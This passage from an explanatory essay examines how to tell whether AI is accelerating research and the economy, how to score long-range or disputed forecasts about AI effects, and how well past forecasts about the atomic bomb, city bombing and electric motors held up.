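0.5 + 0.5/12 ≈ 0.54,

so the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has encountered it in practice: as Claude wrote more code, human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

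Such bottlenecks support Narayanan's objection to Anthropic's September figures, which measure how much of the work AI does, not how fast science advances. The company announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" is level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, at which Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, Claude does large parts of the work under close direction, and more than 90% of the work had reached at least that level. None of the areas Anthropic measured had reached level 5, at which AI works without people.

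Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's help is strong enough to keep accelerating progress with no growth in staff or chips. In their model, the answer depends on three quantities multiplied together:

- how much better methods become when research effort rises
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when methods improve

If the product is greater than 1, the acceleration sustains itself. Under the tentative figures in METR (2026), this requires each additional point on Epoch's index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. METR estimates that the actual gain has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and says it has been rising. The loop would therefore have to be about 1.7 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. Naam's estimate, described earlier, was 5 to 10 times. The two estimates are so far apart that neither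 deserves much weight, and METR describes its 15% and 9% calibration as a very loose first draft.

Even a strong loop might speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by at most half, and then progress slows again unless AI also improves the other process. Conversely, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows, in a simple model, that higher baseline research productivity can speed up progress without making the loop self-amplifying. An analyst might therefore detect a doubling in the pace of progress, correctly credit much of it to AI, and still not know whether it will last.

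### Why productivity can fall first

AI research can speed up without economic growth speeding up too. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad capabilities that raise economic output. AI might improve quickly at tasks that a computer can check but much less at the rest of people's work.

Even useful AI may at first make productivity look worse. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson explained why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To benefit from a technology such as AI, firms have to redesign their work, retrain staff and collect data. National accounts miss many of these investments because they produce nothing that anyone sells.

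A firm might have 100 workers who each produce one unit of output. Suppose it assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI for a year. Output falls to 90 while the number of workers stays at 100, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The next year the ten return to their usual jobs, and the new methods raise output to 115. Measured productivity rises by 28% that year, although the firm is only 15% more productive than when it started. Official figures understate productivity growth while the firm is investing and overstate it once the new methods are in use. On a graph, the fall and later rise look like a J.

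This error in measured productivity can last for decades. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that, counting hidden investment connected with computer hardware and software, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. Weak productivity growth today could therefore mean that AI is achieving little, or that firms are busy reorganising. Economists can't tell which without estimating the missing investment.

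Ordinary fluctuations cause a further delay. Suppose productivity growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and AI raises its average by one point. The average over *n* years has a standard error of 1.5/√*n*, so the increase takes nine years to reach two standard errors. But one year's figures would be enough to detect explosive growth, which Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define as a year in which world output exceeds its previous yearly maximum by more than 30%. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at about even.

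### Nordhaus's indicators

In 2021, the economist William Nordhaus proposed six earlier signs of an economic singularity, which he defined as a point after which advances in computing and AI make economic growth rise rapidly. He concluded that it was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows three of his signs and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation.

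| Nordhaus's indicator | Stanford's treatment, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Machines and software can readily replace workers | Left out: hard to estimate promptly and consistently |
| Productivity growth rises | Neutral |
| A larger share of income goes to owners of capital | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster than output | Left out: the ratio could eventually fall instead |
| Computing makes up more of the capital stock | Mild for computing equipment |
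| More productivity growth escapes the official accounts | Left out: no regular estimates |

Seven of Stanford's 12 indicators were neutral, three gave mild evidence of a takeoff, and two gave strong evidence. The lab saw no decisive evidence overall.

Because of its method, five positive readings are weaker evidence than they seem. The lab uses data up to 2019 to simulate how each indicator might have varied around its 2010 level. It counts a recent value above 80% of the simulations as mild evidence and one above 95% as strong. If the indicators had behaved as simulated, about 2.4 of the 12 would have given a positive reading by chance.

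Both strong readings could also reflect trends that began before modern AI. Capital's share of income was already rising, and so was the share of software and research in business assets. The lab holds each trend flat after 2010, so the continuation of an old trend can count as evidence of takeoff. The lab intended this because it wants to include gains that persist, but it makes these readings poor evidence of any effect from AI.

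### The gap between ability and use

Estimates of how long AI will take to spread vary widely. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades, as with electricity. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander estimates the time between the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the point when AI does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it will be less than three years and a 50% chance that it will be less than ten.

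Alexander starts with the personal computer, which he says took about 20 years to reach most jobs after it became invaluable for them. He thinks AI has spread faster so far. A very capable system could also install itself and train the staff, which firms once had to hire specialists to do. Regulation is his main reason for expecting a longer gap. His figures are personal judgements, and economic data should show some effect long before AI does half of all knowledge work. The figures are still a useful warning, because he gives the same odds for the time from such AI to the point of no return.

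AI use can also grow without much effect on what customers get. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. The apparent size of AI's effect therefore depends on which of these is measured. The extra code might still be valuable later, for instance by making products more reliable.

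### Which indicators move first

Spending and use change first. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows daily AI spending by the company's median researcher rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Before anyone can measure AI's effect on progress, such a rise shows that researchers find it worth using, or at least worth trying. The rise could also reflect higher prices or wasteful use.

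Interest rates should also rise early if investors expect a boom. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. Stanford judges the current level to be neutral, which is weak evidence against a boom because interest rates, like share prices, partly reflect forecasts.

Capability scores would show the change next, perhaps six to nine months after the pace doubles. Output and productivity growth would lag much further behind, except in an explosion. Capital's share of income is no better as an early sign, because it was already rising.

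Some effects show up in economic data only after statisticians revise past figures. American statisticians began to count business software as investment in 1999 and research and development in 2013, and each time they had to recalculate output for earlier decades. If firms are now building equally valuable assets around AI, the productivity figures for 2026 may look quite different once the accounts include those assets.

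## How can a forecast be scored when the outcome is late or disputed?

A claim that an AI capability will have a decisive effect is a forecast, and people normally judge forecasters by comparing their probabilities with what happened. This requires a resolution, the rule for declaring a question answered. A question about rain in Paris on Friday can be resolved that night with a rain gauge, but one about whether AI attacks on substations changed a country's power supply might not resolve until 2035, and half the experts might then reject the answer.

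One common way to score a forecast is the logarithmic rule. A forecaster reports a probability *q* and scores ln *q* if the event happens and ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. Scores are never above zero, and higher is better. A forecaster who believes the chance is 60% expects to score

0.6 ln *q* + 0.4 ln(1 − *q*),

which is highest when *q* is 0.6. Statisticians call a rule "proper" if, as here, forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe.

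This works only if forecasters expect to see the resolution and accept it. At 5% interest, a promise of $100 in 2100 is worth less than $3 today. In some cases, nobody could collect at all. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) gives the example of an adviser who estimates a firm's risk of bankruptcy and will be paid only if the firm survives. The adviser does best by reporting no risk, whatever the actual risk. Questions that resolve slowly also reveal little about skill. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, from Telling the Future, estimates that it takes about 100 questions to distinguish an accurate forecaster from a lucky one.

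Whether an effect is decisive also depends on a counterfactual that nobody will observe. Conditional forecasts do not solve this problem. Suppose one market predicts next year's blackouts if a company releases the substation model, and another predicts them if it doesn't. If the company will release the model only after utilities have repaired their software, the first market may predict fewer blackouts even though the release makes attacks easier. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe the same problem for a health measure that governments adopt only when mortality is high.

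If an outcome is merely expensive to observe, organisers can check a random sample of the forecasts. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule stays proper when there is only some chance that anyone will check the answer. A developer that can afford one laboratory trial could collect forecasts about ten models, pick one model at random to test, and pay forecasters according to that trial alone. If outcomes are decades away or open to dispute, organisers need a substitute for the outcome to score forecasts against.

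### A panel decides

The most direct substitute is a vote on what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a question, put to the institute's panel in April and May 2026, about how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half the panelists would agree that AGI existed. The panel includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. AGI here meant a commercial system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

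The median expert put the chance at 80%. If it happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

These answers do not amount to an even chance of AGI by 2050. The dates assume that the panel does agree at some point before 2100, so the chance that it agrees by 2050 is roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%,

and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. (This is approximate, since medians of separate answers do not combine exactly.)

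The answers are also forecasts of a vote. To answer well, a panelist has to estimate

P(panel agrees) = P(AGI exists) × P(panel agrees if it exists) + P(no AGI) × P(panel agrees anyway).

Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 60% chance that such a system will exist by 2045. The panelist also thinks the panel would have a 70% chance of recognising it, and a 10% chance of wrongly announcing AGI if there were none. An honest forecast that the panel will announce AGI is then (0.6 × 0.7) + (0.4 × 0.1) = 46%. The gap between this forecast and the 60% chance that AGI exists is likely to be large, since people already disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

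Such questions are easy to misread. Panelists who expect 30% of their colleagues to say that AI progress has been rapid may be almost certain that the majority will say it hasn't. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its report on the panel's early results after an error involving a question about what panelists would later judge.

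A panel whose members also make the forecasts has a conflict of interest. Someone who predicted 2060 has a reason to vote "not yet" in 2045. Separate judges would avoid this, but nobody knows who the judges will be in 2060 or how they will interpret the definition. A panel can settle a dispute, but forecasters still have to wait for its verdict.

### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring shortens the wait for a score to a few days. An organiser randomly divides skilled forecasters into two teams. Each team predicts the other's median forecast and is paid according to how close it comes. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might work. If each team expects the other to aim for accuracy, its best way to match the other's forecast is to aim for accuracy too.

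*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) reports two tests of the method. In the first, 1,284 people recruited online made forecasts on ten tasks with checkable answers. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. They paid one group for accuracy under a proper scoring rule and told another that it would earn most by predicting the forecasts of a separate team of superforecasters. The third group had no such incentive.

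Both groups with incentives were more accurate than the group without them. People under reciprocal scoring were slightly less accurate than those paid for true accuracy, but the difference was not statistically significant. They spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources.

This is good evidence that people will work hard to predict a respected group. As Lehmann points out, it is weaker evidence for the full method, because the participants were predicting superforecasters, whom the researchers scored against real outcomes, rather than another team like their own. Participants weren't told how the superforecasters were scored, but they could reasonably assume that their forecasts would be close to the truth. Two teams that know they are only predicting each other have less reason to assume this.

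In the second study, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how many COVID-19 deaths various policies would prevent, which nobody could check. The teams' medians were fairly similar, and each team's medians varied greatly between policies. So the method can produce usable estimates of a counterfactual, but the study could not show whether they were right.

Teams might also agree on a convenient number and skip the research. In a simpler game by Gao and colleagues (2014), which Lehmann reviews, players earned money when their reports fitted those of others. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, while people paid a flat fee were more honest. The game made coordination unusually easy, since people played many rounds and telling the truth took no research. Still, the result is a reason to keep teams apart and change their members often.

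A greater worry is that reciprocal scoring discourages people from using what only they know. Suppose an engineer has found an unpublished flaw in the substation software and puts the chance of a major attack at 70%, but expects the other team to say 20%. The engineer will score best by saying about 20%, so the organiser never learns of the most useful evidence.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, treat reciprocal scores as imperfect proxies for accuracy. They would trust them only where the scores demonstrably reduce random variation or bias, or help predict events that someone can check. They also propose "shadowing", which pairs every long-range question with a second question about the other team's answer. Forecasters get quick feedback on the second question, while their answer to the first stays on record until someone can settle it.

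### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a market to bring out private information like the engineer's. Participants arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, combines them with any private evidence and reports a probability. After each report, the market has a small, fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the last report becomes the reference for scoring the earlier ones. The last few participants receive a flat fee, because too little new evidence arrived after their reports to test them. If the organiser wants an average of 40 scored participants and 10 on the flat fee, the chance of closing after each report should be 1 in 50.

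If the reference is *r* and a participant reports *q*, the score is

*r* ln *q* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *q*).

This is the logarithmic rule again, with the reference in place of the true probability. Against a reference of 0.6, a report of 0.3 scores

0.6 ln 0.3 + 0.4 ln 0.7 = −0.865

and a report of 0.6 scores

0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = −0.673.

The market pays each participant for improving on the previous report. Someone who moved it from 0.3 to 0.6 would earn the difference in score, 0.192, and would lose the same amount for the reverse move.

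The last participant has to come much later, because otherwise someone could score better by lying. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example, scored without the comparison to the previous report, in which a participant's evidence supports a probability of 0.49. An honest report scores about −0.693. If the participant reports 0.99, and the next person believes it and has little evidence of their own, that person will also report about 0.99, and the lie will score −0.055. When many people with independent evidence follow, their evidence outweighs the lie, and lying no longer improves the score.

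Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof relies on five assumptions:

- Participants reason perfectly about probabilities and are indifferent to risk, and they all know this about one another.
- They start with the same beliefs about the answer and about what evidence people might receive.
- Different pieces of evidence always lead a participant to different probabilities.
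- Once the true answer is fixed, one person's evidence reveals nothing about another's.
- Everyone's evidence is at least slightly informative, and nobody's is close to conclusive.

Honest reporting is one equilibrium. Another is for everyone to repeat the same number, but then every scored participant except the first would earn nothing.

The assumption that forecasters have independent evidence is the hardest to satisfy for AI, since most of them read the same test results. Suppose five participants start at even odds, and each has separate evidence that doubles the odds of a decisive effect. Their combined evidence raises the odds to 32 to 1, or a probability of 97%. If all five have only read the same report, the correct odds are 2 to 1, or 67%. But if they treat one another's forecasts as new evidence, the market's forecast will still rise to 97%, and the market will pay them for raising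 it.

Lehmann makes a more basic criticism of a similar market proposed by Ahlstrom-Vij (2020), which closes at a random time and settles at its last price. Lehmann argues that such a market is a bubble with no fundamental value behind it, so there is little reason to expect honest prices apart from people's preference for telling the truth. The proof by Srinivasan and colleagues gives another reason to expect honest prices in their own market, but if its assumptions fail, the same criticism applies.

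Experiments have not resolved the matter. Ahlstrom-Vij asked people to estimate the share of black balls in an urn, and the self-settling market did as well as an ordinary one. However, many participants failed a comprehension test on the rules, so they may have treated the two markets alike. In an experiment with 78 people by Slamka and colleagues (2012), three self-settling designs did slightly worse than an ordinary market, and none of the three beat chance on yes-or-no questions. Lehmann concludes that nobody should yet rely on such methods for policy, and that they have to beat simply asking people what they think. Srinivasan and colleagues call for their design to be tested.

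### Earlier questions that should change the later forecast

An organiser can keep the distant outcome and look for earlier events that would change people's forecasts of it. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues did this in *Conditional Trees* (2024) for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate. They turned the answers into 75 questions with clear resolutions. Eight superforecasters then gave the probability of each event and said how their estimate of extinction risk would change if it did or didn't happen.

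A question is informative if its answer is likely to change the later forecast substantially. The logarithmic rule is one way to measure this. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a decisive effect at 10%, and an earlier event has a 20% chance of happening. The forecaster will raise the forecast to 30% if the event happens and lower it to 5% if it doesn't. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. The forecaster's expected score on the later question is −0.325 now and −0.281 once the earlier answer is known, an improvement of 0.044. That is about 14% of the largest improvement any question could give, since certainty would raise the score to 0.

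By the same calculation, an event that would raise the forecast to 90% but has only a 1% chance of happening is worth about 5.5% of the maximum. It would be far more dramatic, but watching for it is less useful because it will probably never happen.

McCaslin and colleagues also gave their results as a percentage of the maximum. Their best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and an ineffectual response, scored 6.34%. One about AI systems taking away people's rights or access to services scored 3.55%. It resolves "yes" if, for example, AI systems in some country prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting sites scored 0.28%, and one on "human-machine intelligence parity" scored 0.14%.

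Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The result was statistically significant but came from only eight people, who were guessing how they would react to future news. The comparison also favoured the interview questions, because nobody had written the popular ones to help forecast extinction.

An early question can be scored in the ordinary way, but the score measures only how well a forecaster judged the early event, not how well they judged its connection to the later one. Two people could both give the election event a 5% chance and receive the same score, even if one thinks it would make extinction much more likely and the other thinks it would barely matter.

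### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

The best evidence on this question should eventually come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four stages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The organisers paid participants for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

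The tournament included dozens of questions with earlier dates so that researchers could compare accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050. They can use the 2024 results to see who forecast well over two years, but they will not know until 2050 whether the same people also forecast well over 28 years. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* warns that skill at predicting current events may not extend to distant and radically new ones.

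Early results may also fail to show which side is right about the long run. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. If two groups make similar forecasts for 2024, the events of 2024 can't do much to show which group is more accurate. Narayanan, Kapoor and Kokotajlo had the same difficulty when they looked for near-term disagreements.

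Near-term questions give fast feedback on the pace of progress. In the 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. That task length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Experts who had expected slow progress had reason to reconsider within weeks, though the result did not measure how the technology would affect society.

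### When everyone makes the same mistake

Any method that scores forecasters by agreement can reward a wrong answer that many people share. The panel that forecast the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, expected far too many novices with AI to succeed. If the organisers had paid for agreement with that panel, someone who gave the right answer, about 5%, would have earned less than someone who repeated the panel's 27%.

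Supporters of these methods can reply that a shared mistake also spoils an ordinary survey, so the methods should be compared with simply asking people. Reciprocal scoring did better than simply asking in the experiment by Karger, Monrad and colleagues. There is also some evidence that agreement can help identify skilled forecasters. Lehmann describes work by Atanasov and colleagues (2023), who reanalysed two past tournaments. They scored settled questions against the outcome and open ones against other people's forecasts, and found that this identified good forecasters earlier than using settled questions alone. The agreement scores were highly informative in one tournament but barely informative in the other.

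However, paying for agreement can make a shared mistake worse, because it gives people who have noticed the mistake a reason to keep quiet. Mixing in a few real checks doesn't solve this. Suppose the engineer who believes 70% and expects others to say 20% has a 10% chance of facing a score against the real outcome, and otherwise faces one against the other team. Under the logarithmic rule, the engineer's best report is

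0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 20% = 25%.

If the organiser paid a flat fee whenever there was no real check, the forecaster's best report would be 70%. So where any real check is possible, it is better to pay only when one happens and make the prize larger.

The choice of reference group can also determine who looks accurate. In a Forecasting Research Institute study of 22 people, those concerned about AI put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. The table shows how each forecast would score against each group.

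| | Reference: sceptics (0.12%) | Reference: concerned group (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 0.12% | −0.009 | −1.346 |
| Forecast of 20% | −0.225 | −0.500 |

Each side scores higher when its own members are the reference, so the scores can't show which side is right. In the tournament, the people who were best at predicting others' views also gave lower estimates of risk. This could be because good judges think the risk is low, or because people tend to expect others to think as they do, which may make others easier to predict for those with common opinions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. Agreement scores are therefore better for checking whether forecasters have studied the question than for settling a dispute between two sides.

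### A question that survives a dispute

An organiser can combine these methods so that a dispute about effects does not invalidate the whole exercise. Here is an invented example for AI that can attack electricity substations.

| | Question | How it resolves |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | By 31 December 2027, will an AI agent switch off a named laboratory's mock substation in at least 8 of 10 attempts, without human help? | The laboratory's published records, January 2028 |
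| Events | From 2028 to 2030, will cyberattacks cause at least 1 million home-days without power in five named countries? | Regulators' outage records, mid-2031 |
| Effect | Was the total in each of those three years at least double what it would have been if AI had not improved after December 2026? | Vote of 12 jurors, December 2031 |
| Other forecasters | What median probability will a second group give to a "yes" on the effect question? | The second group's answers, within a week |

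The capability question specifies a test and a pass mark, so nobody has to judge whether the ability is important. The organiser cancels that question if the laboratory runs no test. The events question counts all cyberattacks, whether or not anyone can prove AI was involved. Only the effects question requires a counterfactual, and it specifies exactly which world to compare with. It also requires the doubling to last three years, since a brief rise would not be decisive.

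Forecasters answer the questions about events and effects twice, once assuming that the AI agent passes the laboratory test and once assuming it fails. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey that similarly asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters about the effects of several hypothetical scenarios. The organiser later scores only the answers for the test result that occurred. The gap between a forecaster's two answers shows how much the test result changes that person's forecast, but it is not an estimate of what the AI agent would cause.

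The organiser draws the jurors by lot from people who made no forecasts, such as grid engineers and statisticians, and gives them all the same evidence. This might include a comparison of utilities that repaired their software early with those that repaired it late. The answer is "yes" or "no" if at least eight jurors vote for it, and "unsettled" otherwise. Forecasters also give a probability for "unsettled".

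Suppose a forecaster gives 15% to "yes", 50% to "no" and 35% to "unsettled", and the jury splits seven to five. The forecaster scores ln 0.35, or −1.05, slightly better than the −1.10 for giving each answer a third. Choosing "unsettled" to avoid commitment is risky, because anyone who gives it 90% will score −2.30 or worse if the jury reaches a verdict. Without this third answer, a split jury would have to count as "no", and the highest score would go to whoever had been most certain that AI would make no difference.

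## Were the decisive effects of earlier technologies foreseen?

Forecasts about AI may take decades to check, but enough time has passed to check some forecasts about older technologies. People made large claims early on about the atomic bomb, the bombing of cities, the electric motor, the railway and the year 2000 computer bug, and many recorded their reasons. Historians can therefore check which parts held up, though in every case they still disagree about what would have happened otherwise.

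### The atomic bomb

In March 1940 Frisch and Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, described to the British government a weapon that nobody had tried to build. They predicted an explosion equal to about 1,000 tons of dynamite, which would probably destroy the centre of a big city (*Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*). They also warned that radioactive material carried by the wind would kill people miles away.

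They had no direct experiments to rely on, but other physicists had shown that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus and that each split released two or three more neutrons. In a large enough lump of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, these neutrons would split further nuclei faster than they escaped through the surface. The mass of the smallest such lump is called the critical mass.

No one had measured how easily fast neutrons split uranium-235, so Frisch and Peierls assumed that almost every collision would do it. They calculated that a neutron would travel 2.6 cm on average before hitting a nucleus, and that the critical radius was 0.8 times that distance, or about 2.1 cm. At the density they assumed, 15 grams per cubic centimetre, the mass of such a sphere is

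(4/3)π × 2.1³ × 15 ≈ 580 grams,

which they gave as 600 grams. The modern value is about 46 kg, according to Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, who attributes the error to an overestimate of how readily the nuclei split. The estimate was too low by a factor of 77. Most of that comes from cubing the radius, which was about four times too small.

The conclusion held despite this error. Frisch and Peierls imagined a plant that produced 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, 1 kg would take ten days and 46 kg would take 460 days, a serious delay but an acceptable one in a long war. They called the critical size the only uncertainty and pointed out that anyone who separated a small sample of uranium-235 could settle it.

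Later estimates of the critical mass were more cautious. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) reports that MAUD, a British government committee of scientists, gave 9 to 43 kg in 1941. An American committee gave 2 to 100 kg that November. The MAUD Committee (1941) admitted that nobody could test the principle on a small scale, because less than a critical mass does not explode. It nevertheless concluded that a bomb was practicable and "likely to lead to decisive results in the war". It expected the material for the first bomb to be ready by the end of 1943.

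The first atomic bomb test, in New Mexico in July 1945, showed within seconds that the bomb worked. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the bomb as a true milestone for this reason, in contrast to AGI. The test was of a complicated plutonium bomb. The simpler uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later had never been fully tested, because the engineers trusted their calculations. It exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, within the range of 5,000 to 20,000 tons that General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had predicted in April. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, also wrote that the bomb should be "a decisive factor" in winning the war sooner.

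Historians still dispute how much the atomic bombs contributed to Japan's surrender. The Hiroshima bomb fell on 6 August 1945. Soviet troops invaded Japanese-held Manchuria early on 9 August, the Nagasaki bomb fell later that day, and Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. The two bombings and the invasion came so close together that historians cannot separate their effects by dates alone.

Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, argues that the Soviet invasion mattered more than the bombs in Japan's decision to surrender. Japan's leaders had hoped Moscow would mediate a peace on better terms than the Allies' Potsdam Proclamation offered. The day after Hiroshima, the foreign minister was still pressing his ambassador in Moscow for an answer. The Supreme War Council did not meet until the morning of 9 August, after the invasion had begun.

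The historians Sadao Asada and Richard Frank give more weight to the atomic bomb. Japan's emperor told his foreign minister on 8 August 1945 that the new weapon made it less and less possible to continue the war. The prime minister said that December that the council had planned to fight a decisive battle against an American landing, and gave up once the bomb made a landing unnecessary. Hasegawa replies that the prime minister was comparing atomic bombs with ordinary air raids, so his statement doesn't show that the bomb outweighed the invasion.

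The emperor's public statements support both the atomic bomb and the Soviet entry into the war as reasons for Japan's surrender. In his message to the nation on 15 August, he mentioned a "new and most cruel bomb". Two days later he told his soldiers and sailors that the Soviet Union had entered the war, and did not mention the bomb. He may have chosen each reason to suit its audience.

*Racing the Enemy Roundtable, Frank on Hasegawa* also divides the surrender into two steps. Someone with authority had to decide on it, and then the armed forces had to obey. Senior officers feared that commanders overseas would refuse. Different events may have caused the two steps, in which case no single event decided the outcome.

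Hasegawa thinks Japan would almost certainly have surrendered before 1 November, the planned date of an American invasion, if the Soviet Union had attacked and the United States had not dropped atomic bombs. Asada thinks it might not have. Hasegawa also thinks the two bombs would probably not have ended the war without the Soviet attack, but he cannot say what a third or fourth would have done, or all seven that the Americans expected to have by November. Whether the bomb alone would have ended the war therefore depends on whether "the bomb alone" means the two bombs that were dropped or a continuing campaign.

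The two sides partly agree. In a reply to Asada published by History News Network, Hasegawa accepts that the Hiroshima bomb and the Soviet attack had a cumulative effect. He and Frank reject the older claim that Japan was about to surrender before Hiroshima.

### The bombing of cities

Giulio Douhet, an Italian general, argued in *The Command of the Air* (1921) that aircraft would decide future wars. He predicted that bombers would get past any defence and wreck cities with explosives, fire and gas, and that terrified civilians would force their governments to make peace. British leaders feared much the same. *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), Richard Titmuss's official history, recounts that in 1937 official planners expected a German air attack lasting 60 days to kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million.

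The planners multiplied the weight of bombs they expected by 50 casualties per ton, a ratio they took from a few raids on London in the First World War. At that ratio, 1.8 million casualties would require

1,800,000 / 50 = 36,000 tons,

or 600 tons a day for 60 days. The ratio was already doubtful. Over the whole of the earlier war, roughly 300 tons of bombs had caused about 4,800 casualties in Britain, or 16 per ton. With that figure, the same 36,000 tons would have caused about 580,000 casualties, a third as many.

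Bombs, rockets and flying bombs killed about 60,000 British civilians in the Second World War, a tenth of the number planners had expected in two months. Germany did not begin its main campaign against British cities until September 1940, a year into the war, and it never used gas. The millions of mental casualties that psychiatrists had predicted did not appear.

The forecast may have been wrong partly because officials acted on it. They expected mass deaths from air raids, so they moved about 1.5 million people out of the cities in September 1939 and handed out shelters and gas masks. Some of the evacuees would otherwise have died. But evacuation cannot explain the whole difference between the predicted and actual deaths, since many evacuees had gone home before the heavy raids began.

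Douhet's claim that bombing would break civilian morale was less accurate. Planners had some evidence against it before the war. Italian aircraft killed about a thousand people in Barcelona in March 1938, and the city held out until Franco's army took it ten months later. During the war, Allied bombing killed at least 300,000 German civilians without provoking a revolt, and German arms production roughly tripled between early 1942 and the summer of 1944.

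The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official inquiry, concluded in 1945 that Allied air power had been "decisive in the war in western Europe". It gave much of the credit to attacks on oil plants and railways. If that is right, bombing was decisive for a different reason from the one Douhet gave.

The rise in German production doesn't show that bombing failed, because production might have risen further without it. The survey estimated the loss from bombing at about 9% of production in 1943 and 17% in 1944. Suppose a country makes 100 units of arms in one year and 150 the next, and bombing prevents 17% of what it would have made in the second year. Without the bombing it would have made

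150 / 0.83 ≈ 181 units.

The records show growth of 50%, but the true effect of the bombing is a loss of 31 units. An analyst also has to count the guns and aircraft that Germany used to defend its cities and could have sent to the front, and what the bombers cost the Allies. Historians still disagree about the balance.

The survey's best-known counterfactual, from 1946, was that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably before November, even without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry into the war or an invasion. Hasegawa and Frank both reject this claim, citing the historian Barton Bernstein, who showed that the survey's own evidence did not support it. Frank adds that the people who wrote the survey wanted to improve the air force's reputation.

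Yet Frank thinks the survey contains evidence for another route to the same outcome. On 11 August 1945, American commanders ordered their bombers to attack Japan's railways instead of burning its cities. Food was already scarce, so destroying the railways would have caused mass flight and famine. This might have forced a surrender, but it could also have killed millions of people. Someone who asks what would have happened "without the atomic bomb" therefore has to specify what the conventional bombers would have done.

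### Electric motors

According to the economic historian David (1990), farsighted engineers already expected by about 1900 that electricity would transform factories, shops and homes. They had good technical reasons. In a typical factory, one steam engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts wasted energy and had to keep turning even when only a few machines were in use. Putting an electric motor on each machine would make the shafts unnecessary and let managers arrange machines in the order of the work.

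The first public power stations in London and New York opened in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still provided less than 5% of mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Motors reached about half of factory power roughly two decades later. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) dates the resulting surge in manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War.

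A factory gained little if its owner replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts. The larger gains came from putting motors on individual machines and building lighter, single-storey factories around them. Owners had little reason to abandon a working factory to do this, so many waited until the old equipment wore out.

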